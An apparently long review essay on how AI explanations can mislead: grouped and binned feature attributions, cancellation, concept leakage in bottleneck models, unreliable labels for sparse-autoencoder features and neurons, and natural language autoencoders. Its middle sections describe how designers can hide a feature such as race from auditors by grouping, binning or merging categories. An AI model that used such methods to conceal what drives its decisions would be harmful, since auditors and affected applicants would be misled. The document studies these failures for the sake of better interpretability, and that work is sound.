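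This is the best evidence for the argument against abstracted features, because a designer who replaces "videos watched" and "homework attempted" with "participation" also shows the whole in place of the parts. If readers react to features as these students reacted to staplers, they will feel they understand "participation" better without knowing any more about it.

### Familiar parts can mislead too

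Rozenblit and Keil found that the more of a device's parts were visible, the better people thought they understood it, and the correlation was strong. This is a reason to doubt that designers should always show the parts. But Zemla and Corral point out that devices with mostly visible parts tend to have fewer parts, so they may really be easier to understand. Their own experiment avoids this problem by using the same devices in both groups.

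However, a dismantled stapler is a set of springs and metal strips that few people could name, let alone put back together. Seeing them probably reminds people how little they know. Showing people "videos watched" and "homework attempted" may not prompt any doubt, because these features are as familiar as "participation". A list of parts with a number beside each also looks a lot like a mechanism.

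In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how non-experts use different kinds of explanation, participants felt that feature attributions, a "breakdown and weights of features", answered both "how" and "why" questions. One participant said that a health explanation showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". That assumes the factors cause the outcome, which attributions do not show.

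Even a reader who avoids this mistake cannot see how the parts interact. Suppose two fictitious models predict a student's chance of finishing a course from only two facts, and a quarter of all students fall into each row of this table:

| What the student does | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watches videos and attempts homework | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only watches videos | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Only attempts homework | 0.50 | 0.40 |
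| Neither | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The average prediction is 0.50 in both models. For a student who watches the videos and attempts the homework, the Shapley values are also the same, at +0.15 for each activity. An instructor who sees these values might encourage an inactive student to start with the videos, since they are less work. Watching them would raise the student's prediction from 0.20 to 0.50 in Model 1 but leave it unchanged in Model 2, where videos count only for students who also attempt the homework.

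The argument against disaggregated features therefore resembles the one against abstracted features. Readers recognise each part and see its weight, so they believe they know how the model combines them. The explanation does not show how the parts interact, and because the list looks complete, readers have no sign that anything is missing. Researchers could test this by asking instructors what would happen if an inactive student began watching the videos. The argument would fail if most replied that they couldn't tell from the explanation, or if showing familiar parts lowered people's confidence as much as the dismantled stapler did. Until someone runs that comparison with features, the evidence from devices is a reason to worry about both kinds of explanation, and somewhat more about abstracted ones.

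### When a gap does harm

The best reply to this view is that every useful explanation leaves something out. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, observes that even scientific explanations are always incomplete, because the world is too complex for anyone to know every cause and condition. If incompleteness were enough to create false understanding, nobody would understand anything. Zemla and Corral make a similar point about bicycles: a person can ride one, or work out that it won't go because the chain is loose, without fully understanding how it works. On this reply, an omission is harmful only if the user's task depends on what is missing. The theory that people decide by gist also supports this reply.

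Suppose a tutor has time to phone the 20 students with the lowest participation scores. Most sensible formulas for the score would produce much the same list, so the tutor loses little by not knowing which one the designer chose. But if one of the students objects that they read every lecture transcript instead of watching the videos, the tutor needs to know what the score counts.

In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) is not very worried about shallow understanding. Laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and most people overrate them. Scientists may not be so different, but Keil argues that science still works because they learn to draw on what other people understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses the same experiments to warn that scientists may also overestimate how well they understand things, and looks for ways to improve their explanations.

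The reply answers the complaint that "participation" leaves out a formula, since a short explanation isn't necessarily false. It is weaker against the point about missing signs. The tutor will look up the definition only if they realise they need to, and a student who never objects gives them no reason to check. Relying on other people's knowledge, as Keil's scientists do, also requires knowing the limits of one's own. Designers can anticipate some tasks that require the omitted information, but users will keep finding new ones.

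A label such as "participation (videos and homework only)" would deal with the tutor's problem by adding only four words. It leaves out the formula, but it corrects the most likely misreading and shows that someone chose what to count. Readers may still overlook it, as Kulesza and colleagues' participants overlooked their list.

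## Does a grouped feature still say what the model does?

Readers can learn what a feature contains from a label such as "participation (videos and homework only)", but the number beside it can still misrepresent the model. Researchers can check much of the number's fidelity to the model by calculation, without a user study.

Suppose the fictitious bank merges income and debt into one line called "financial stability". For applicant A, income contributed +0.25 and debt −0.25, so the explanation becomes:

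| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 |
| Financial stability | 0.00 |
| Missed payments | −0.10 |
| Region | 0.00 |
| Applicant A's score | 0.50 |

The numbers are correct and add up to A's score. But A would probably conclude that only the missed payments mattered, when in fact the two strongest influences, income and debt, cancelled out. If A paid off half the debt, bringing it down to the average of 10,000, the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. An applicant with average income and debt would also see 0.00 on this line, so it does not distinguish average finances from a high income with heavy debt.

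A loan officer who only wants to know whether A's finances are better or worse than average still gets the right answer, which is neither. But the line doesn't show what the model responded to or what to change.

A designer can avoid cancellation by ignoring signs. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing which groups of patient features to keep in a model, averages the absolute SHAP values of a group's members. For applicant A that would give (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25, which shows that the group matters but not in which direction. Adding an irrelevant feature to the group would also lower the average, here from 0.25 to 0.17.

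### Two ways to score a group

When features interact, the group's score also depends on how the software calculates it. Suppose another lender's model outputs 1 for applicants who have proof of income, proof of address and a clean payment record, and 0 for everyone else. If we start with an applicant who has none of these and add them one at a time, the output changes from 0 to 1 when we add the last one. Each item comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

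Now the lender groups the two proofs under the name "documents". The software can add up their Shapley values, which gives 2/3, or it can treat the group as a single player whose members always arrive together. The second method leaves two players, each of which comes last half the time, so "documents" gets 1/2. For the same model, the documents look twice as important as the payment record under the first method and equally important under the second.

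The general rule comes from breaking a prediction into separate effects, each of which appears only when a particular set of features T is present. Shapley values share each effect equally among the features in T. Summing therefore gives a group G the fraction of T's members that belong to G. If the groups are the players, they share the effect equally among however many groups T touches:

$$\text{summing: } \sum_{T} d(T)\,\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|} \qquad\quad \text{groups as players: } \sum_{T:\,T\cap G\neq\emptyset} \frac{d(T)}{m(T)}$$

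Here d(T) is the size of the effect and m(T) is the number of groups with at least one feature in T. The lender example has one effect of size 1, which needs three features from two groups. This gives the values 2/3 and 1/2.

The two methods agree if every effect stays within one group, because both then assign the whole effect to that group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the scores match if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. The bank's weighted sum has no interactions, and its software draws unknown values from all applicants, so both methods give "financial stability" a score of 0.00.

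The rule also explains one result from Jullum and colleagues' simulations. When they added interactions between pairs of features in different groups to a linear model, the two methods still agreed as long as the features were independent. Both methods split an effect that needs one feature from each of two groups equally between those groups. The simulations also showed a large gap between the methods for a second model, which had curved pairwise interactions. Under the rule, there should have been no gap, so sampling error in their estimates may be responsible.

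### Why splitting a column changes its importance

The number of columns a developer uses for a feature can change how important it looks. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 only to people who have a clean payment record and live in one particular postcode. The postcode and the payment record each get 1/2 of the credit for that score. If the developer stores the postcode as three columns, one for each digit, all three have to match. The credit is then split equally among four columns, and the postcode's three get 3/4 in total.

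*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives the general formula for a case where people sell training data and could register under several names to earn more. If n players are all needed and one of them splits into k, its total share grows by a factor of nk / (n + k − 1). For the postcode, that is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. One-hot encoding can even reverse an attribution's sign. When Amoukou and colleagues simulated a model with one categorical feature, the summed attributions of its columns often had the opposite sign to the attribution of the feature itself.

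They therefore recommend treating all the columns of a category as one player. Jullum and colleagues go further and see no reason to prefer summing for any group, partly because the sums are not in general true Shapley values for the groups. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion, also for sellers of data. They prove that summing is the only method that meets a few basic fairness requirements and keeps a group's value the same however the other players are divided. When groups are the players, the lender's payment record gets 1/3 if the two proofs appear separately and 1/2 if they are grouped as "documents". A designer could therefore make the payment record look more important just by grouping the other features.

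The disagreement is partly about what counts as a unit. Data for sale comes in individual records, so the proof by Lee and colleagues has a natural starting point. A table of features has no such unit, since a developer can store a postcode in one column or three. Treating columns as one player makes sense when they exist only because the software requires them. For features that readers know separately, such as income and debt, summing has the advantage that the group's total matches the detailed list underneath.

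The Owen value is a compromise that treats the groups as players and then divides each group's share among its members. The lender's payment record would get 1/2 and each proof 1/4. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* recommends the Owen value for one-hot columns. Each feature gets its own value, and the values within a group add up to the group's score, but they still depend on the grouping.

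### When features are correlated

Grouping can also make an explanation more accurate. When several features carry similar information, Shapley values divide their joint contribution among them, and a reader may dismiss each one as minor. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping such features so that the joint contribution is visible. Grouping also makes the calculation feasible. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in each Shapley value by a factor of more than ten trillion.

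Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, found this pattern in data on 521 teenagers. Their model predicted a symptom of depression and was nearly additive, so the contributions of different features were easy to combine. To score a group, they added up its features' contributions for each person, took the absolute value of the total, and averaged the result over everyone. The most important single feature was emotional stability, a personality trait, but the most important group was life events and trauma. The features in that group were highly correlated, so each looked weak alone, and only five were among the top 20.

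The same method can make important features look unimportant. In artificial data, Bosschieter and colleagues created two features that pushed the prediction in opposite directions. The group scored slightly higher than either feature alone when the two were independent, but lower than either when they were highly correlated, and its importance approached zero as the correlation approached one. The paper's real-world example is disease in old age, where age raises the risk, medication lowers it, and older people take more medication. If the bank's high earners also tend to have large debts, many applicants will resemble applicant A, and "financial stability" will look unimportant across the model.

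Correlation causes another problem, which grouping may ease. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can at once describe a single model accurately, stay the same when a developer retrains it, and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. In their example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, 20 retrainings on the same data could rank income as the main factor about half the time and the ratio the other half. Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, but if a lender tells a rejected applicant that the reason was "mainly your income", retraining the model on the same data could have changed that reason.

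Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. Grouping should also help if retraining only shifts credit between members of the group, as they assume it does in one common type of model. Grouping is also fairly safe in this example, because a higher income lowers the ratio of debt to income, so the two features usually push the score in the same direction. But income and the amount of debt usually push in opposite directions if high earners borrow more. A designer who groups features because they are correlated needs to check whether they also push the score in the same direction.

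### What bins do to an explanation

Binning groups values within one feature instead of combining several features. It can distort explanations that rely on a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one near a single case. LIME, the best-known program of this kind, generates many variations of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. To make numbers easier to read, LIME divides each numeric feature into four bins by default, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes.

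In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) explain that this loses information twice. First, all the values within a bin become identical. Then the program records only whether a variation falls into the same bin as the case, so the three other bins become identical too.

Suppose, for example, that income is the only feature, the model's average scores in the four income bins are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the applicant is in the 0.6 bin. If the program generates equally many variations in every bin and weights them equally, the scores in the other three bins average 0.47, and the applicant's income has a contribution of +0.13 in the explanation. If it generates four times as many variations in the top bin as in each of the others, that average rises to 0.63, and the contribution becomes −0.03. The model is the same in both cases, and a higher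 income would still raise the score. Sokol and Flach derive mathematically how the explanation depends on the number of variations in each bin.

They propose choosing the boundaries by fitting a decision tree to the model's predictions, so that the model behaves as uniformly as possible within each bin. These boundaries can conflict with the semantic ones that Zytek and colleagues favour, because the model's behaviour may change in the middle of the subalpine zone. A designer could test the familiar boundaries first, and look for others only if predictions vary widely within a zone.

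### Hiding a feature inside a group

Designers can also use cancellation and broad names to conceal a feature's contribution. Suppose a lender's model uses race, and for one applicant race contributes −0.12, income +0.08 and education +0.03. The applicant sees a single value of −0.01 for "socioeconomic factors". The total is correct, but the applicant would have no reason to ask about race from either the name or the number.

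This can happen without any intention to deceive. Jullum and colleagues warn that grouping may "disguise single feature contributions". They illustrate their method with a model of car insurance claims, in which they put 13 features into a group called "personal information". For a single mother of four, this group raised the predicted chance of a claim more than any other. They find this unsurprising given her long commute and two children who drive, but the group also contains gender and single parenthood. One number for all 13 features cannot show which of them raised the prediction, so Jullum and colleagues drew an out-of-scope inference from their own explanation.

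Comparisons between a group and a single feature need similar care. In a second study, of deaths after hip replacement, Bosschieter and colleagues found that a group of community factors was about eight times as important as race. The group included median income and the shares of residents who were born abroad or did not speak English, which may well be correlated with race. The type of model they used divides shared information evenly among highly correlated features, so some of the importance it could have assigned to race may be counted in the community group instead.

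Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how far a company could deliberately alter a model's explanations through the way it prepares the data. In their scenario, the company gives the prepared data to an auditor, who runs SHAP on a model they cannot open. The model predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. In one person's explanation, age was the most important feature. Without changing the model, the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin, and age fell to fifth place.

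Software then searched for the bin boundaries that would make age look least important, with the constraint that the explanations still add up to the model's original decision at least as often as with equal bins. With only two bins, they did so for 88.6% of people. Merging categories hid the importance of race even more effectively. In a second model, which predicted who had public health insurance, putting Black and White people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98% of explanations still matched the original decision. An auditor who checked only whether the explanations added up to the decision would usually find nothing wrong.

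Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how people react when an explanation hides a feature. They first asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse: it used race and gender but ignored the two features that the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations, which predicted the model's decisions almost equally well but mentioned different features. Of the students, 41 saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

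| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agrees with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, but chance does not easily explain a gap as large as that between 10% and 70% or more. The students' written reasons also suggest that they were mainly looking for race and gender. An explanation could leave these out and still predict the decisions because other features in the data were correlated with race and gender. High agreement with a model's predictions therefore does not show that an explanation is faithful in the fuller sense of naming what the model uses.

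The study hid features by omitting them rather than grouping them. A group at least keeps race's contribution in the total, and a reader who asks for the members can find it. But if people decide whether to trust a model by scanning for words they object to, the label "socioeconomic factors" would probably reassure them in much the same way as leaving race out.

### Training on a group or explaining with it

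The bank could calculate "financial stability" before training and give the model that feature instead of income and debt. Or it could train the model on income and debt and combine them only in the explanation. The two approaches avoid different errors.

If the model receives only the combined feature, the software doesn't have to translate anything or choose between summing and treating the group as one player, because the group is already a single input. The model also can't respond to individual members of the group in ways that the combined feature conceals, though it may be less accurate.

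Training on the combined feature does not remove cancellation, however. Suppose the bank defines financial stability as rescaled income minus rescaled debt. Its original model gave the two features weights of +0.20 and −0.20, so a new model that gives financial stability a weight of 0.20 gives every applicant the same score as the original model. Applicant A's financial stability is 1.25 − 1.25 = 0, which is average, and its attribution is 0.00. This accurately describes the effect of the model's input, but A could still raise the score by 0.25 by paying off half the debt. The cancellation now happens in the feature's formula, which an explanation of the model does not show unless the designer includes it.

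Retraining also changes what a low attribution means. In another set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained new models on binned ages and merged racial categories. Age and race usually became less important, and other features became more important. These explanations may be accurate, since a model given only "under 50" has less information about age. An auditor would still want to know whether the other features were serving as proxies for age or race.

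A designer who combines features only in the explanation can group them differently for different readers and keep the detailed attributions available. But every problem with scoring groups still applies, and a group may not correspond to anything the model calculates.

The model in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) combines some advantages of both approaches. It divides 23 home-equity credit features into named subscales, calculates a risk score for each subscale, and combines the scores into a prediction. A loan officer can see the subscale scores the model used and open each subscale to see what each feature added. Strong effects can still offset each other within a subscale, but the officer can see when they do. The names and formulas are also fixed in advance, whereas a neural network that learns its own version of a concept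 can encode extra information in it, a problem known as concept leakage. The researchers report that a carefully designed model of this kind need not be less accurate than more complicated ones.

### Checks that a designer can report

Designers who group features can publish a few simple figures alongside the result:

| Check | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Size of the group's total, divided by the sum of the sizes of its members' attributions (1 means no cancellation, 0 means complete cancellation) | "Financial stability": 0 / 0.50 = 0 |
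| Spread within the group | Highest attribution minus lowest | "Financial stability": 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.50 |
| Scoring method | Score by summing and as one player | "Documents": 2/3 and 1/2 |
| Boundaries | Score again with different bins or groups | Age: first place and fifth place |
| Retraining | Score again for several trained models | Income and the debt ratio change places |

Cancellation and spread are most useful when considered together. The bank's three region columns for applicant A (+0.02, −0.01 and −0.01) cancel as completely as income and debt, but their spread is only 0.03, so showing region as a single line hides much less. When cancellation is nearly complete and the spread is larger than the applicant's distance from the average score, as with "financial stability", the designer should show the group's members separately.

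One applicant's figures may not be typical, so the designer also needs them for the whole dataset. Bosschieter and colleagues' method makes this easy, because a group's importance can never exceed the sum of its members' importances. A group that falls far below this limit contains features that often work against each other. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that do not rely on attributions, such as shuffling all of a group's columns and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Caraker and colleagues use five models to detect a ranking that is unstable under retraining.

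If every feature in a group pushed the prediction in the same direction, none of these figures would reveal that the group included race, because no effects would cancel out. The designer therefore has to name the features in the group, and readers need some way to ask about them. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants from their original pool explore the bail model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six said they would trust it.

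## Do names given to concepts inside neural networks fit what the networks use?

Anyone who doubts the label "financial stability" can ask the bank what went into it, but a neural network often has no formula that a person could read. The network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, and training determines what each number responds to. To explain the network in words, researchers either train it so that some of these numbers match human concepts or look for numbers that already seem to match one. In both cases a person supplies the name, and readers may take it as a full description of what the number responds to.

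### Models that answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts, usually with something as simple as a weighted sum. With one popular dataset, the model scores 112 attributes of a bird from a photograph, then uses the scores to choose among 200 species. People can read the scores, correct any that look wrong, and get a new answer.

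This works only if each score contains only what its name suggests. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that the true concept does not. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A clinician who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

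A smaller example shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the fictitious bank trains a model on bank statements with a single concept, "steady job". Four kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Steady job | Gambles | Score for "steady job" | Repays the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.95 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 | No |
| No | No | 0.05 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.05 | No |

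If the bank counts any score above 0.5 as "yes", the steady-job concept is correct for every applicant. The second stage predicts repayment only for scores above 0.8, and its predictions are always correct too. But someone who knew only whether each applicant had a steady job could be right about at most 75% of them. The model does better because its scores also encode gambling: applicants with steady jobs get 0.60 if they gamble and 0.95 if they don't. A loan officer would probably read 0.60 as doubt about whether the applicant has a steady job. If the officer checked the payslips and raised the score to 1, the model would wrongly predict that the gambler will repay.

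Training that rewards both stages together encourages this. Lowering the gambler's score from 0.95 to 0.60 makes the answer much more accurate while making the concept only slightly less so.

### How researchers detect leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a score reveals about the answer than the true concept would:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

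Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, I(ĉ, y) is how much of that uncertainty knowing the model's score removes, and I(c, y) is how much knowing the true concept removes. In the bank example, knowing whether an applicant has a steady job removes 38% of the uncertainty about repayment and knowing the score removes all of it, so leakage is 0.62.

They also replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, which should not reduce accuracy if the scores mean what their names suggest. On one artificial table of data, they compared two models that were 99.3% and 99.5% accurate on concepts and 99.0% and 99.1% accurate on answers. Given the true concepts, one model did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts from the start, while the other did 30 percentage points worse. For a pair of image models with perfect accuracy on both concepts and answers, the gap was 67 points.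 Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

Other tests look for information where there should be none. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". The paper's test predicts the answer from only the least relevant concepts, and there is leakage if the model's scores for those concepts predict it better than their true values do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. The paper's own model passed, but an earlier one leaked strongly because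 its second stage predicted the answer from continuous scores.

A low leakage figure can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which compares four designs on a set of artificial benchmarks, reports a leakage of 0.052 for the standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored well because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so nothing needed to leak through them. Some other designs have a bypass that gives the second stage extra information about the input, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall substantially without the bypass. A list of concepts would not fully explain any such model.

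The surest remedy for leakage is to train the two stages separately and round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. In the bank example, 0.95 and 0.60 would both become 1, and accuracy would fall to 75%. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) confirm in *CBM-Bench* that models with continuous scores leak more, but also that models with rounded scores are harder to train and often less accurate. Parisini and colleagues report that giving concept accuracy more weight in training reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. They also list missing concepts among the causes, so the bank's best option might be to add "gambles" as a second concept. The model could then be accurate without leakage, but only if its designers thought to include gambling.

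A model can also be accurate about a concept, such as a bird's wing, while relying on something else in the photograph. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for a concept came from the part of the image that people had marked as showing it, and the results were consistently weak.

### Naming what a network has already learned

Most large models have no concept bottleneck, so researchers look for concepts after training. Single neurons, the individual numbers in the lists a network computes, seemed a poor place to look because many responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

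A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle this. It rewrites the first network's activity x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping almost every f at zero. A dictionary may have 16,000 or 65,000 entries. Researchers call these entries features, but "learned features" is a safer name because a model's inputs are also called features, and these entries come from inside the model.

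After training, a researcher or a language model labels a learned feature by reading the passages in which it is most active and describing what they have in common. To score the label, researchers can have another language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then compare the predictions with the real activity. This test, which is similar to forward simulation, measures how well the label describes when the feature is active, but not whether it describes what the network does with the feature.

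In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May, two learned features both looked like "green" from the passages that activated them most, but they affected different answers. Both were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second turned out to concern the codes that programmers use for colours. When the model was asked about the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

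The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given question, and a language model ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, its average score was 0.457 when it saw the top passages, which are the usual evidence for a label. This was barely better than guessing. Adding information about which later features each one influences improved the score to 0.381. The test included only ten groups, and the researchers chose them to be hard.

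### When a tidy label has holes

Labels can also be too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Labels that are too broad, covering text on which the feature stays inactive, are harder to notice because that text doesn't appear among the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

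*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this with features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always clear. One of the two problems it describes is feature splitting, in which one learned feature in a small dictionary becomes two or more in a larger one. For example, "starts with L" might become one feature for capital L and another for small l. To detect a split, the researchers predicted the first letter from the best feature, then from the best two. Adding the second feature made the predictions much better for L but made little difference for N.

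Feature absorption is more troublesome. Suppose the network's activity for the word "short" is s + t, where s is the pattern for "starts with S" and t is the pattern for the rest of the word. An autoencoder could store s and t separately, and both features would be active for "short". Or it could store s and the combined pattern s + t, and only the combined feature would be active. Both options reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the second needs one active feature instead of two, and training rewards using fewer. The "starts with S" feature is then active for "sun" and "seven" but not for "short".

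The label "starts with S" would still look excellent, because every passage that activates the feature does contain a word starting with S. But a reader would be wrong to infer that the concept is absent whenever the feature is inactive. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features, so breaking the network's activity into finer parts does not necessarily produce more reliable names.

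However, Alshami and colleagues found that, among models that discover their own concepts, those based on sparse autoencoders had concepts that were more coherent and more likely to have a single meaning.

### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about labeling neurons by the passages that activate them most. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model from Google, and read the ten from each source that activated a given neuron most. On text from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it seemed to detect historical events or sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

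Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons), and 14% of the random sets. So a clear pattern in the top sentences was not evidence that the researchers had found a unit with a special role. The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources.

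Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why the patterns people see in a neuron's top sentences can mislead. Each source of sentences covers a narrow part of the language. BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the ten sentences that activate a neuron most often come from one small cluster and resemble each other whatever the neuron does. People are also good at seeing patterns, and one annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences while another reported 23 in 40. Some meanings did hold across sources. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose in all four sources, far more than chance would produce. Within a single source the figure was 23–30%, so most of these relationships did not hold across all four.

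The label given to a neuron in an image model can depend on the example images used to choose it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 neurons twice with the same method but different sets of example images, and 60 received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other.

Researchers later used the phrase "interpretability illusion" in a separate dispute about methods that alter part of a network's activity to find out what that part does. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov et al.'s definition would count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions.

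More recent work suggests that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work found. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, and Cammarata stresses that the new one depends on what counts as a single job.

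In one of the essay's examples, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The change makes sense in hindsight, but a label based on the neuron's original role would have predicted its later behaviour badly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out in reply that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate how models would behave in unexpected situations. Labels that fit ordinary text, as neuron 221's did on each source, may be least dependable in those situations.

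### How many concepts a person can use

Even accurate names are useful only if people can apply them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, showed each of them ten photographs, and asked which of four scenes a model had predicted for each photograph. Some participants marked which concepts from a list, such as "bed" or "sofa", were in the photograph, and each scene got a score based on those marks. Others saw ten example images for each scene instead.

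| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct marks led to the model's answer, so the wrong predictions in the concept groups came from people missing concepts or marking absent ones. Naming the concepts gave little or no advantage over showing examples, and it took longer.

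Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, whereas existing methods used hundreds. The limit rests more on participants' preferences than on their performance, which was not tested with more than 32 concepts. When asked to trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. But their recognition of concepts fell by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts, while their predictions were about as good with 32 as with 8.

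They also doubted that the networks used the concepts in the explanations. "Toilet" and "shower" were both harder for a network to learn than "bathroom", which they were supposed to explain. A network that recognises bathrooms better than toilets probably does not recognise a bathroom by first finding the toilet.

### Turning activity into text

By late 2026, two leading teams had moved away from trying to name every part of a network. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), and the team there now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without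 writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into ordinary language was proving feasible.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. A copy of the language model receives a snapshot of the original's activity and writes a short description of it. A second copy has to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require the description to be true.

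The descriptions can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, the description suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the difference back into activity and added it to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

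But many of the details are invented. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which show that 64% of statements about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details. These figures cover only statements about the text, which researchers can check directly, unlike statements about what the model believes.

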